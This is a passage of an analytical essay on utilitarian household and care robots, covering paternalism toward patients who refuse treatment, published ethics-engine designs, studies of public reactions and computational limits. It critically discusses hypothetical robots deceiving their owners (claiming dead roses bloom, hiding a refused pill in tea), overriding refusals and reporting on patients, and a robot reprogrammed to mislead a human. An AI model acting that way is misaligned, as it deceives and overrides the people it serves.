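Engineers would have to make other choices before a robot could follow the instruction to maximize well-being. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) call these choices "free variables" in *Which consequentialism?* and argue that people have conflicting intuitions about how to set them.

According to a summary on LessWrong, an online forum, even people who agree that only pleasure and pain matter disagree about how much each experience is worth. People who want to satisfy preferences disagree about what a preference is, and about whether it has to come true or the person only has to feel that it has. Suppose Nora wants her late husband's roses to survive the summer. The robot has to water them if her preference must come true, but if she only has to feel that it has, the robot could let them die and tell her they're blooming, as long as she doesn't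 find out.

Another open choice is whether the robot should maximize total or average well-being. Suppose Nora is at 6 points when she is alone. When her sister visits, Nora rises to 7, but her sister, who is recovering from an illness, is at 3. If the robot counts whoever is in the house, the visit raises the total from 6 to 10 but lowers the average from 6 to 5, so a robot that maximized the average would have a reason to keep the sister out.

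Shulman and colleagues think these choices matter, even though utilitarians who disagree in theory often recommend similar actions. They argue that people's moral judgments come mostly from unconscious intuitions, and that the theories people give as reasons are largely rationalizations. A human utilitarian who thought of lying about the roses would probably feel that something was wrong and look for a reason not to, but a robot with only the explicit theory would have no such feeling to stop it.

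Shulman and colleagues therefore reject installing a moral theory that philosophers have settled by debate alone. They're also cautious about letting a machine learn values from examples, because it might generalize from them incorrectly. They recommend that designers use findings from moral psychology and neuroscience. Those findings could show which intuitions an explicit theory leaves out, but not which intuitions are right, so someone would still have to set the variables.

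### When the patient refuses

Paternalism means overriding or steering a person's choice for their own good. A robot that maximizes a health score is paternalistic by default, because a refusal doesn't count in the score. Robohub, a robotics website, describes Jack, who is 42, severely obese and partly paralyzed after a stroke. His doctor has told him to eat healthily, but he orders his care robot to bring him junk food. Robohub asks whether the robot should put his health or his autonomy first, and whether it matters who owns the robot.

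If the meal raises Jack's risk of death by one in 100,000, it lowers his expected score by up to 0.02 points. Utilibot 1.0 gives no weight to his enjoyment or wishes, so even this tiny loss is enough to make it refuse, unless refusing would somehow harm his health. The same reasoning applies if Nora wants to take off her wireless monitor while a friend visits, because removing it carries a small expected harm to her health and her privacy has no score.

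How the robot responds to a refusal depends on the actions that engineers give it. Cloos calls giving aspirin and oxygen "non-threatening actions" and doesn't explain what the robot should do if the patient refuses them. A robot that can only make suggestions is just annoying, but if it also controls the kitchen or the medicine cabinet, the person may be unable to get food or medicine that it withholds.

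Version 2.0 would count Jack's enjoyment of the meal and his irritation at being refused it, so it would sometimes give in. But his refusal of healthy food would still matter only through its effect on how he feels.

### The medication-reminder robot

Susan and Michael Anderson made respect for autonomy a separate factor in their robot's decisions. They programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics, to remind patients to take their medicine. They report in Scientific American that Nao can find a patient, walk over with the medicine, talk to the patient and e-mail an overseer, usually a doctor. They describe it as the first robot whose behavior is guided by an ethical principle.

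The doctor enters five pieces of information:

- the time at which the patient should take the medicine;
- the greatest harm that could result from missing it;
- how long that harm would take to occur;
- the greatest benefit the patient could get from taking it;
- how long it would take to lose that benefit.

From these, the robot calculates how far each possible action satisfies or violates the duties to prevent harm, do good and respect autonomy. These levels change over time, as Lucas and Comstock illustrate with a patient called Edith, who is an hour late with her medicine but not yet in danger. A reminder scores −1 for autonomy and 0 for the other two duties, so the robot leaves her alone. As the danger grows, the reminder's scores for preventing harm and doing good each rise to +1 and then +2, and the robot reminds her. It notifies the doctor only when Edith could come to harm or lose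 considerable benefit.

In the same illustration, the robot reminds Edith every five minutes for two hours before it decides whether to notify anyone. Her autonomy score stays at −1 throughout these 24 reminders. The Andersons recognize that reminding a patient too often can violate autonomy, but a robot would need a score that worsens with each reminder to take this into account.

The robot's handling of refusals has a larger gap. The Andersons' program had learned from medical cases to challenge a refusal only if the patient's decision wasn't fully autonomous. In their article for Scientific American, the Andersons omit this condition and say the robot should challenge the patient whenever it would otherwise fail to prevent harm or severely neglect the patient's welfare. The robot assumes that the patient is a competent adult, and none of the doctor's five entries records why the patient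 is refusing. It would therefore give the same reminders and send the doctor the same e-mail whether the patient had forgotten the pill or rejected it on religious grounds.

The Andersons could reply that reminders and e-mails are mild, since the robot never forces anyone to swallow anything. The design protects patients mainly by limiting the robot to a few actions, rather than by how it weighs duties. Even so, a competent patient may object to a robot that reports on her. Lucas and Comstock took the Andersons to mean that the robot would never override a fully autonomous patient, which is true only if reporting on her doesn't count as overriding her.

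The Andersons later planned for a wider range of behavior. Slides for a 2017 talk, hosted by Internet2 (2017), list seven duties, including keeping commitments and preventing the patient from staying immobile too long. The robot can charge itself, look for tasks, remind, engage with the patient, warn or notify. It still has a duty to respect autonomy, but must now weigh it against six others.

### Why weights alone don't work

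*Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do* (Pontier and Hoorn, 2012) describes a simpler method. Its program for healthcare robots uses the same three duties from medical ethics, with fixed weights of 1 for autonomy, 0.74 for not doing harm and 0.52 for doing good. The program rates how well an action serves each duty on a scale from −1 to +1, multiplies each rating by the duty's weight and adds up the results. Pontier and Hoorn meant this as a shortcut to total utility, since working out every consequence for everyone would take too long.

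They tested it on six cases in which a patient refuses treatment, and compared its choices with those of expert ethicists. The totals below follow from the weights. (The published totals differ by up to 0.04.)

| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept refusal | Ethicists' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, from an irrational fear | **0.76** | −0.76 | Try again |
| Life-saving antibiotic, for religious reasons | **0.76** | −0.26 | Accept |
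| Antibiotic against mild complications, for religious reasons | 0.13 | **0.37** | Accept |
| Medicine that only eases symptoms, because of a false rumor | −0.24 | **0.24** | Accept |
| Chemotherapy for a few more months, because he denies having cancer | **0.13** | −0.13 | Try again |
| Simple surgery for a growth on his face, probably from depression | **0.02** | −0.02 | Try again |

With these weights, the program gives the wrong answer in the second case. Pontier and Hoorn fixed this with a rule that adds 2 points to any action that fully respects autonomy. The program's answers then matched the ethicists' in all six cases.

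Different weights wouldn't have solved the problem. Let w be the combined weight of the two duties other than autonomy. In the chemotherapy case, trying again scores −0.5 + 0.5w and accepting scores 0.5 − 0.5w, so trying again scores higher only if w is more than 1. In the case of the religious patient who will die, accepting scores 1 − w and trying again scores −0.5 + w, so accepting scores higher only if w is less than 0.75. No value of w meets both conditions, so with these ratings, a robot that just adds up weighted duties cannot match the ethicists' judgments in both cases.

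The extra rule treats a fully autonomous refusal as close to a veto, but a slightly lower autonomy rating can change the outcome. If the program rated acceptance of the religious patient's refusal at 0.9 for autonomy instead of 1, he would lose the 2 points and the robot would try again. Pontier and Hoorn question whether he is free of pressure from a religious leader, and whether any patient is ever fully autonomous. They add that a patient's free request for euthanasia would get the same ratings as his refusal, though many countries forbid active euthanasia.

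The case of the man with the growth on his face shows why a robot needs to measure more than vital signs. The growth doesn't harm his health, but it has damaged his career and social life, and Utilibot 1.0 would detect no problem. Pontier and Hoorn's program favors surgery, but only narrowly. If the weight for doing good were 0.49 instead of 0.52, the program would not choose surgery.

### How people judge a robot that forces medicine on a patient

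In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2022) studied what people think of these decisions. Participants read a story set in 2035, in which a doctor orders a nurse to make sure an unwilling patient takes a medicine. The nurse is a human or a robot, and either forces the medicine on the patient or disobeys the doctor and respects the refusal. Participants then rated the decision from 1 to 7 on ten items, such as whether it was morally right or inhumane.

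People generally preferred the nurse who respected the refusal. They judged the robot about as favorably as the human when it respected the refusal, but more harshly when it forced the medicine. The table shows how much lower the robot's average rating was in that case.

| Participants | Version of the story | Robot's rating compared with the human's |
|---|---|---|
| 135 library visitors | Basic story | −0.97 |
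| 981 people online | Nurse is competent | −0.58 |
| 981 people online | Nurse is incompetent | −0.68 |
| 267 library visitors | Patient is unchanged the next day | −0.56 |
| 267 library visitors | Patient dies the next day | −0.70 |

The penalty for the robot also appeared in an online experiment with 500 people, in which the doctor giving the order was either a human or an AI. Participants preferred that a refusal be respected, except that they thought better of an incompetent human nurse who obeyed the doctor than of one who didn't.

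The story favors the patient's side because the nurse has information that the medicine isn't strictly necessary. People might accept force more readily if the patient would otherwise die. Respecting the refusal always meant disobeying the doctor, so the experiments can't fully separate approval of autonomy from approval of disobedience.

Laakasuo and colleagues also interviewed 30 residents of nine care homes in Finland, whose average age was 80, about the version in which a robot uses force. The most common reactions were aversion, fear and unpleasantness, mainly because the patient had lost control. Some residents focused so much on the loss of control that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Some thought a human would be worse, because a human would know what they were doing, but many pointed out that a patient could at least ask a human for reasons.

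A few of the residents who needed the most care reacted less strongly and "supposed they would get used to anything". This is a problem for measuring well-being by feelings, because a robot that did so would calculate that overriding people does the least harm to those who have already lost the most control over their lives.

People have more mixed views of a nurse who insists on treatment but doesn't use force. For *Ethics 4.0* (2023), researchers gave 524 people, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, a similar story in which the nurse either accepts the refusal or tells the patient that she will have to take the medicine. Participants saw the nurse who accepted the refusal as warmer, but also as less competent and less trustworthy. A company that wanted people to trust its robot might therefore make it insist.

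Laakasuo's team later studied decisions about euthanasia and ending life support. According to AlphaGalileo's *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less than those made by humans*, people were generally less accepting of these decisions when an AI made them than when a human did, but the difference disappeared when the patient was awake and had asked to die. In both lines of research, people seem to mind a machine less when it does what the patient wants.

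All of these participants judged stories, and there is little evidence about how real robots handle refusals. *Acceptability and Usability of a Socially Assistive Robot* evaluates a robot with a language model in a geriatric care institution, but residents could find a robot acceptable and easy to use without ever refusing its advice. Even refusals to human staff are poorly understood. *Medication refusal in residential aged care homes* (2026) notes that very little interview-based research exists on medication refusal, and that care workers, rather than residents, usually control the medicines.

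Experience with a simpler machine suggests that the setting matters. Pontier and Hoorn mention that staff in a postnatal ward loved a hospital robot called TUG, while workers in a cancer ward found the same robot rude and annoying, and some kicked it. A score that ignored the setting would miss this difference.

### Counting autonomy as part of well-being

Utilitarians can reply that the Utilibot's fault is leaving out an important part of well-being, not trying to maximize it. Lucas and Comstock's imagined assistant, HedonMed, counts feeling in control as a major part of happiness. In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, they summarize its attitude in one principle: "The duty to respect autonomy is satisfied whenever welfare is satisficed." They argue that no reasonable, informed person would accept a loss of autonomy that wasn't in their best interests overall. That may be true, but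 a reasonable person might also reject some losses of autonomy that *are* in their best interests.

If autonomy matters only because people like to feel in control, the robot can override a person's choices without lowering her score by hiding what it does. Suppose Nora refuses her heart pill, and the robot crushes it into her tea. If she never finds out, she feels as much in control as before, so her score changes only because her health improves. The risk of discovery gives the robot some reason not to do this, but an equally good reason to hide the pill more carefully.

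Counting satisfied preferences would help, because the robot frustrates Nora's wish not to take the pill whether or not she finds out. But Nora also wants to stay alive, so the robot would have to weigh these wishes against each other. If it counted only the wishes she would have with full information, it might decide that she would want the pill.

Engineers could instead treat making one's own decisions as good in itself and give it a score. Suppose the pill would lower Nora's risk of dying this year from 4% to 3%. On Cloos's scale, that reduction is worth about 20 points. The robot would give her the pill if it subtracted 10 points for overriding her, but not if it subtracted 50. Even with the 50-point penalty, the robot would override her for any treatment that cut her risk by more than 2.5 percentage points.

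To respect the religious patient's refusal of an antibiotic, when death is almost certain without it, the robot would need to give autonomy a score of nearly 2,000 points, about the whole distance between death and perfect health. But if the same score applied to the man with the irrational fear of medicine, the robot would let him die without trying to change his mind. The score therefore has to depend on how free and well informed each decision is. Vital signs can't show that, since a man with a lifelong faith may have the same pulse as one who believes a false rumor. Cloos chose vital signs because a machine can measure them, but the robot would need to understand people's reasons.

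A robot that adds up autonomy can also trade some of it now for more later. If Nora dies, she'll make no more decisions, so a robot that maximized her autonomy over her lifetime might force one pill on her today to protect ten years of future choices. Most people who value autonomy think others should respect it rather than maximize it.

A better utilitarian reply is to treat a refusal as evidence. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people usually know their own interests better than others do. If Nora refuses the pill because it makes her dizzy, her refusal points to a side effect that the robot's monitor missed. The robot should ask why she refused, lower its estimate of the pill's value and perhaps suggest that she ask her doctor about an alternative. This suits the Utilibot, which already asks questions to update its probabilities.

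But Nora may have no new information to offer and may just say that it's her decision. A robot that relied on its estimates would still calculate that she should take the pill. Engineers could program the robot not to give medicine that a competent adult has refused, and justify the rule on the utilitarian ground that robots will often misjudge what is good for people. The robot could still remind her and explain the risks. But it would have to let her make choices that it calculated were bad for her, so it would no longer always take the action with the highest expected well-being.

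## What the robot would have to sense, predict and compute

A robot with a perfect measure of well-being can still choose badly if it misreads the situation, predicts the wrong outcome or runs out of time to calculate. Cloos concentrated on how the Utilibot would make decisions and assumed the rest of the robot would work.

### What Cloos assumed

The design assumes that the robot can:

- move around the house, know where it is and keep track of people;
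- see, handle objects and plan its movements;
- hold a conversation;
- read its owner's vital signs from a wearable monitor;
- look up medicines and poisons in databases, perhaps with online updates;
- observe everything relevant to its choices, because the test home is full of sensors.

Cloos cited a robot that gave museum tours as an example of conversation, and one that helped nursing home residents as an example of tracking people. A museum guide doesn't need to handle a kettle, though, and capabilities that work well in separate robots might still be hard to combine in one that works in a kitchen.

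Rodney Brooks wrote in his 2002 book *Flesh and Machines* that robots can't recognize harm. Cloos responded by proposing that a robot measure harm instead. If Nora falls, her pulse and blood pressure change, and the robot can detect these changes without understanding what harm is.

But Nora's pulse changes only after she falls, so monitoring it can only detect harm that has already happened. To prevent the fall, the robot has to notice that the floor is wet, that she is wearing slippers and that she has just put down her book to get up. That takes the kind of perception that Brooks said robots lacked.

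### Robots and monitors in 2026

Brooks's remark is less true now than it was in 2002. AI models that take both pictures and text as input can detect from a photo of a kitchen that the bleach is too close to the salad. They learn about such dangers in their general training, whereas the Utilibot's engineers would have had to enter each product and its dangers in a database.

Robots' dexterity still lags behind their knowledge. *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that a single model could control a humanoid robot's whole body and walk it across a room to tidy up, though its dexterity still lagged. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the next version, released in November, as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. In a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid running Google DeepMind's models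 picked and packed car parts with 96% success. *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (InfoQ, 2026) adds that the developers wanted robots to learn faster and work more safely in unstructured places.

A home, unlike a production line, is unstructured. Even a 96% success rate would be too low for some chores there. A robot that made Nora's tea every day at that rate would fail about 15 times a year. Most failures would mean spilled or missing tea, but one might leave the gas on.

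Independent tests give lower figures. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests general-purpose language models on controlling a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practices a task five times and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

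Progress is fast, though. In *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, reports the share of benchmark tasks on which the best system succeeds in at least four out of five attempts. It was 17% in August 2025, 25% a year later and 43% by November 2026. Playground projects that, at the recent pace, the top system will be able to do 90% of the hardest tasks on a major real-robot benchmark within a year, at about $12 per task. For now, robots are slow, and most of the tasks set for real robots remain unsolved.

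An 80% completion rate is also a modest standard. A robot that completed each of the Utilibot's three chores (mopping, making tea and cleaning the countertop) at that rate would finish all three on only about half of days, if failures are independent. These tests count completed tasks, so they provide little evidence of whether a robot would notice a hazard unrelated to its task.

Wearable monitors have improved too. An ordinary smartwatch can record a simple electrocardiogram (ECG), estimate blood oxygen, and detect hard falls and signs of atrial fibrillation. But Apple warns users that its watch's ECG app can't detect a heart attack or a stroke, two of the three emergencies Cloos wanted the first Utilibot to recognize.

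Continuous monitoring can also produce far more false alarms than real ones, because strokes are rare. As an invented example, suppose a monitor checks Nora for signs of a stroke every hour and wrongly raises the alarm one time in 1,000. That makes about nine false alarms a year. If her risk of a stroke is 1% a year, there will be almost 900 false alarms for every real stroke. During the day, the robot could dismiss most of them by asking Nora whether her arm feels numb. At night, it would have to either wake her or risk ignoring a stroke.

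### Whether to give the aspirin

If the robot correctly concludes that Nora is probably having a stroke, it then has to predict what each treatment will do. Cloos gave the Utilibot the same routine for every medical emergency, which includes a chewable aspirin and oxygen through a mask. Cloos writes that for strokes, an aspirin of 160 to 325 mg greatly reduces the risk of "reinfarction" and death, citing a 1997 handbook on emergency heart care. That is a standard dose for a suspected heart attack, and Cloos may have carried the advice over to strokes.

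Most strokes happen because a clot blocks an artery in the brain, but in the United States about 13% are bleeds. Aspirin makes blood less likely to clot, so it can help with a clot and worsen a bleed. The symptoms overlap so much that doctors need a brain scan to tell the two apart. If the scan shows no bleed, they usually give aspirin within a day or two. The usual first-aid advice for a suspected stroke is to call an ambulance and not to give aspirin. Many stroke patients also have trouble swallowing and could choke on a tablet.

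An expected utility calculation can explain this advice. Let b be the probability that a stroke is a bleed. Suppose that aspirin lowers the risk of death by half a percentage point if there is a clot, and raises it by 5 points if there is a bleed. (These numbers are invented too.) On Cloos's scale, where death and perfect health are 2,000 points apart, that is a gain of 10 or a loss of 100. Compared with never giving aspirin, giving it at once is worth:

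10 × (1 − b) − 100 × b = 10 − 110b

| Probability of a bleed | Value of giving aspirin at once |
|---|---|
| 5% | +4.5 |
| 9.1% | 0 |
| 13% | −4.3 |
| 40% | −34 |

With these figures, the robot should give aspirin only if the chance of a bleed (b) is below about 9%. But it would do better to call an ambulance and let the hospital give aspirin after a scan. If waiting preserves 9 of the 10 points for patients with a clot and avoids all the harm to patients with a bleed, it is worth 9 × (1 − b). Giving aspirin at once is then better only if b is below 1%, and a robot with no brain scanner is unlikely ever to be that sure there is no bleed.

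The Utilibot would still have made this mistake with more careful arithmetic, because the network that models the owner's health in Cloos's example has only a single variable for stroke. The robot could calculate an 86% probability that Nora was having a stroke and still have no estimate of whether it was a bleed. Engineers could easily add a variable for bleeding, but they would first have to know that it mattered.

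The robot may also confuse a stroke with a heart attack, for which early aspirin usually helps. Cloos notes that a stroke can make the ECG look like that of a heart attack. Suppose that in a heart attack, giving aspirin at once is 20 points better than waiting for the ambulance. In a stroke with a 13% chance of a bleed, it is about 12 points worse than waiting for the scan. The robot should then give the aspirin only if it is more than about 38% sure that Nora is having a heart attack and not a stroke. Asking her to smile and raise both arms could help a lot in telling the two apart, since strokes often weaken one side of the body.

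Oxygen is a simpler case. Doctors don't routinely give it to stroke patients whose blood oxygen is normal. The Utilibot's monitor measures blood oxygen, so the robot could check the reading before giving oxygen.

For a suspected stroke, a fixed rule to call an ambulance and give no aspirin would therefore do better than Cloos's routine. The rule also comes from a calculation, but medical researchers have already done it, using far more data than one household robot could collect.

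### Robots that simulate what will happen

Researchers have built simple robots that predict the results of possible actions before choosing one. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol, and his colleagues Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu equipped a robot with a "consequence engine". *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) explains that the engine simulates every available action before the robot moves, using a model of the robot and its surroundings. A separate layer of software then scores the outcomes and selects among them. A fall into a hole scores 10 for danger, and a collision scores less.

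Winfield's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014) gives the rule the robot follows. If a human would be equally safe whatever the robot does, it picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action with the least dangerous outcome for the human. So the robot normally avoids bumping into people, but it may bump into someone to keep them from falling into a hole.

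The team tested this with small wheeled robots called e-pucks, one of which stood in for the human. The hole was virtual. The experimenters gave the first robot its location, but the "human" robot couldn't detect it and drove straight toward it. In every run, the first robot left its own route, intercepted the other one and then carried on to its goal.

The experimenters then added a second "human" robot heading for the hole and gave the rescuer no rule for choosing between them. In 33 runs, the rescuer saved one robot 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. It clearly had time to save one in those 14 failures, but it sometimes started toward one robot, detected the other, changed course and reached neither in time.

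The rescuer saved 22 of the 66 robots. If it had picked one at random and stuck with it, it would have saved at least 33. It kept choosing the best next move without counting the time it lost by switching targets. A planner like the Utilibot's, which compares whole courses of action, is meant to avoid this, but its model would have to include how long the robot takes to turn around.

Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015) quotes the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who thought it fair to call the robot ethical in a limited sense, because it can attend to consequences, which almost every moral theory takes into account. Winfield calls it an "ethical zombie" because it can't justify its choices and has to follow the harm-minimizing rules its programmers gave it. The robot tries to make the human's outcome less dangerous, but it isn't utilitarian, because it has no rule for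 adding up benefits to different people.

Winfield and Dieter Vanderelst later switched to Nao robots, humanoids about 60 cm tall. The review *Functional advantages of an adaptive Theory of Mind for robotics* (2019) describes four tasks they based on Asimov's laws: self-preservation, obedience, human safety, and human safety combined with obedience. The robot kept another Nao, which again played the human, from coming to harm.

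In another experiment, the "human" has to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which is correct, and the robot knows the answer. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, describe how the robot decides what to do about once a second:

1. It considers five actions, which are doing nothing, walking to either button and pointing at either button.
2. It guesses which button the human wants from the direction she is walking in.
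3. It predicts where both of them will end up after each action, assuming that they will stop if they come within half a meter of each other and that the human will always go where it points.
4. It scores each outcome and takes the action with the highest score, provided that the best and worst scores differ by more than 0.2.

The score for either of them depends on the predicted distance d, in meters, from the wrong button:

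q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Someone who ends up on the wrong button scores about 0.08, while someone a meter away from it scores more than 0.99. The robot's behavior depends on whose score it maximizes, which Vanderelst and Winfield could change with a single line of code.

| Robot | What it maximizes | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Pointed out the correct button when the human headed for the wrong one |
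| Competitive | Its own score | Went to the correct button itself, sometimes blocking the human |
| Aggressive | Minus the human's score | Pointed to the wrong button when the human headed for the correct one |

The ethical version is an altruist in Gips's sense, with a weight of 1 for the human and 0 for itself. The aggressive version needs to know just as much about what is good for the human. In the later version of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) worry that a dishonest manufacturer, a careless user or a hacker could turn an ethical robot into an aggressive one. They suggest encrypting a robot's ethical rules or having it check them against a secure server, but doubt that this would stop determined hackers. They conclude that the risk raises serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into robots such as driverless cars.

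The same danger applies to the Utilibot. Someone who reversed the signs on its health scale could make it use its information about Nora's medicines and where she kept the bleach to harm her. But leaving out the ethical rules might not make a 2026 robot much safer from hackers, because the language model that controls it may already contain information about medicines and bleach.

These experiments show that a robot can act well by simulating outcomes when the outcomes are easy to predict. In the button experiment, four overhead cameras tracked reflective beads on the robots' heads, a desktop computer controlled the robots, and the "human" was programmed to go wherever the robot pointed. Nora might not go where the robot points, and if she were walking toward the kitchen to fetch her glasses from the hall table, the robot couldn't infer that from her direction alone.

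### Whether anyone could calculate all the consequences

Allen, Varner and Zinser objected that no machine could calculate every consequence in time to act. Cloos replied that total well-being is a standard for judging whether an act is right, not a method for deciding what to do.

The reply is a good defense of utilitarianism as a moral theory. A theory can be true even if nobody can compute what it recommends, just as a chess position can have a best move that no player can find.

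This defense is weaker for the Utilibot, which still has to finish an expected utility calculation in time to act. Cloos partly concedes the problem, writing that the Decision Network, the module that attaches values to outcomes, captures the main idea of the utilitarian procedure "barring the stipulation" that an agent could account for the effects of all its options on everyone.

Without that stipulation, the robot can finish its calculation because the design leaves most of the world out. Utilibot 1.0 has one person to monitor, three chores, a short list of medical emergencies and a laboratory that supplies the sensor readings. These restrictions make the calculation feasible, though Cloos credits the distinction between a criterion and a procedure.

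Limiting the consequences the robot considers may be reasonable, since people also ignore nearly all the consequences of making a cup of tea. But if total well-being is the criterion, the engineers need some reason to think that the omitted consequences don't matter much, and the chance that a neighbor might slip on the wet floor clearly matters. The distinction between criterion and procedure allows the robot to use an imperfect procedure, but it doesn't show that this one is good enough.

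### How quickly the calculation grows

The philosopher Jakob Stenseke has worked out how hard some of these calculations are. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* starts with an easy case, in which an oracle instantly tells the agent how good each action's outcome would be. Choosing the best of n actions then takes about n steps. But the agent can also combine actions, and a combination may be better or worse than its parts suggest. Mopping is good and so is making tea, but doing both may mean that Nora walks across a wet floor to fetch her cup. The agent therefore has to check every combination, and if the order matters too, as it does here, there are many more plans to check.

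| Possible actions | Combinations | Plans, if order matters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | About 6.6 billion billion |

A robot that checked a billion plans a second would need about 210 years to get through the last number of plans, even with the oracle and even if it never repeated an action.

Faster computers help only to a limited extent, because the number of possible action sequences multiplies with each further action the robot considers. Vanderelst and Winfield's robot simulated five actions about once a second and looked only one action ahead. Looking ten actions ahead, with five options each time, would mean simulating 9,765,625 sequences, which would take more than three weeks at the same rate. A computer a million times faster would finish in about two seconds, but would need about seven months to look twenty actions ahead.

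Real planners avoid checking every sequence of actions. The Utilibot's method, policy iteration, works well if there aren't too many states. But each yes-or-no fact that matters, such as whether the floor is wet, whether the burner is on or whether Nora is awake, doubles the number of possible states, so thirty such facts produce over a billion.

Without an oracle, the robot also has to estimate probabilities. Calculating exact probabilities in Bayesian networks is, in general, NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time, meaning one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Stenseke points out that even approximating these probabilities to a guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard.

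Particle filtering, the approximation that Cloos chose, is often fast, but it can miss rare events because it represents the owner's health as a set of guesses. Suppose the robot keeps 1,000 guesses and the chance that Nora is having a stroke is 1 in 1,000. The chance that none of the guesses includes a stroke is 37%. If the ECG then changes, the robot has no stroke guesses to give more weight to, and its estimate will leave out a stroke until a later update happens to add one. With 10,000 guesses, the chance of having no stroke guesses falls below 1 in 20,000, but each update takes ten times as long.

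The calculation is quick for some networks, such as those in which each variable depends only on the one before it. There is also a fast approximation method with guaranteed accuracy for networks that contain no probabilities close to zero. That guarantee would not cover Nora's case, because the probability that she is having a stroke at any given moment is very close to zero.

The later Utilibots would face harder problems. Version 2.0 has to plan without being certain which state it is in. Planning this way for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Planning this way for an unlimited future is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. Version 3.0 adds a second person and game theory. Stenseke lists several problems about finding stable outcomes when two or more people respond to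 each other's choices, and most are also hard.

A robot looking after ten residents in a care home would also have to decide every minute whom to watch. Stenseke illustrates this with a kindergarten that has more children than babysitters, where a child nobody is watching may get up to mischief. The general form of the problem is called the "restless bandit" problem, and even finding an approximate solution to it is PSPACE-hard.

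Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible and that developers should aim for the best possible results with limited resources. The first part holds at least for undecidable problems. But these results describe the worst cases of general problems, and a particular home may be much simpler. Stenseke acknowledges that hard problems may cause no trouble when they are small. Delivery companies plan good routes every day, although finding the very best route is NP-hard. Likewise, Nora's robot can choose a safe time to mop without finding the optimal one.

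The results undermine any promise that a household robot will always choose the action with the highest expected well-being. The robot will choose the best of the plans it had time to examine, according to a simplified model. If it injures someone, it may be hard to tell whether its values were wrong or its search was too short.

### What engineers build household robots to do

The leading robots of 2026 don't appear to attempt the Utilibot's calculation. Gemini Robotics 2.5 is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements. Artificial Analysis gives each model a task and counts how often the robot completes it. Playground also ranks systems by how well they do set tasks. Neither evaluation requires a robot to work out what would be best for everyone in the room.

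Developers mostly add safety as a set of limits on how a robot may carry out its instructions. In January 2024 Google DeepMind described AutoRT, a research system in which language models suggested tasks for a group of robots. Its "robot constitution", partly inspired by Asimov's laws, prohibited tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. The robots also stopped automatically if the force on their joints got too high, and a human supervisor with an off switch kept them in sight. Under these rules, a robot could not have given Nora an aspirin or used an electric kettle to make her tea. Later robots have more freedom, but training methods such as SafeVLA also treat safety as a limit.

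There are exceptions, such as the 2017 design for a utilitarian home robot that Tolmeijer and colleagues list, but no major developer seems to be building a household robot to maximize total well-being.

Following instructions and rules can take less computation than maximizing well-being, which is one reason to prefer them. Stenseke reports work by Felix Lindner and colleagues on how long it takes to judge whether a plan of action is morally permissible. Checking a plan for forbidden acts takes time proportional to the plan's length. The utilitarian test is PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm is efficient in every case. An instruction also spares the robot a search through everything it might do. When Nora says "mop the kitchen", the robot doesn't have to consider whether reading to her would do more good.

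Giving the robot rules to follow would not remove all of this work. As Stenseke points out, a rule of the form "in situation X, do Y" is quick to follow only if the robot can recognize X, and only if Y is right in every case of X. The best way for a machine to obey "do not harm others" might be to do nothing, and the more it can do, the harder the rule is to follow. As a remedy, *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke 2025) proposes developing moral machines from the bottom up, with close attention to the human activities they will take part in. For a care robot, that would mean starting with how good carers work rather than with a general theory of right action.

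A robot that only follows instructions would also leave gaps that the Utilibot was meant to fill. If Nora collapses, she can't tell the robot to call an ambulance. Engineers could instruct it in advance to call for help in a medical emergency, but it would then have to recognize the emergency, with the same imperfect monitors and the same false alarms. Similarly, a robot with a rule against mopping where someone is about to walk doesn't have to assign a number to the harm of a broken hip, but it still has to notice that Nora has put down her book and is about to get up.
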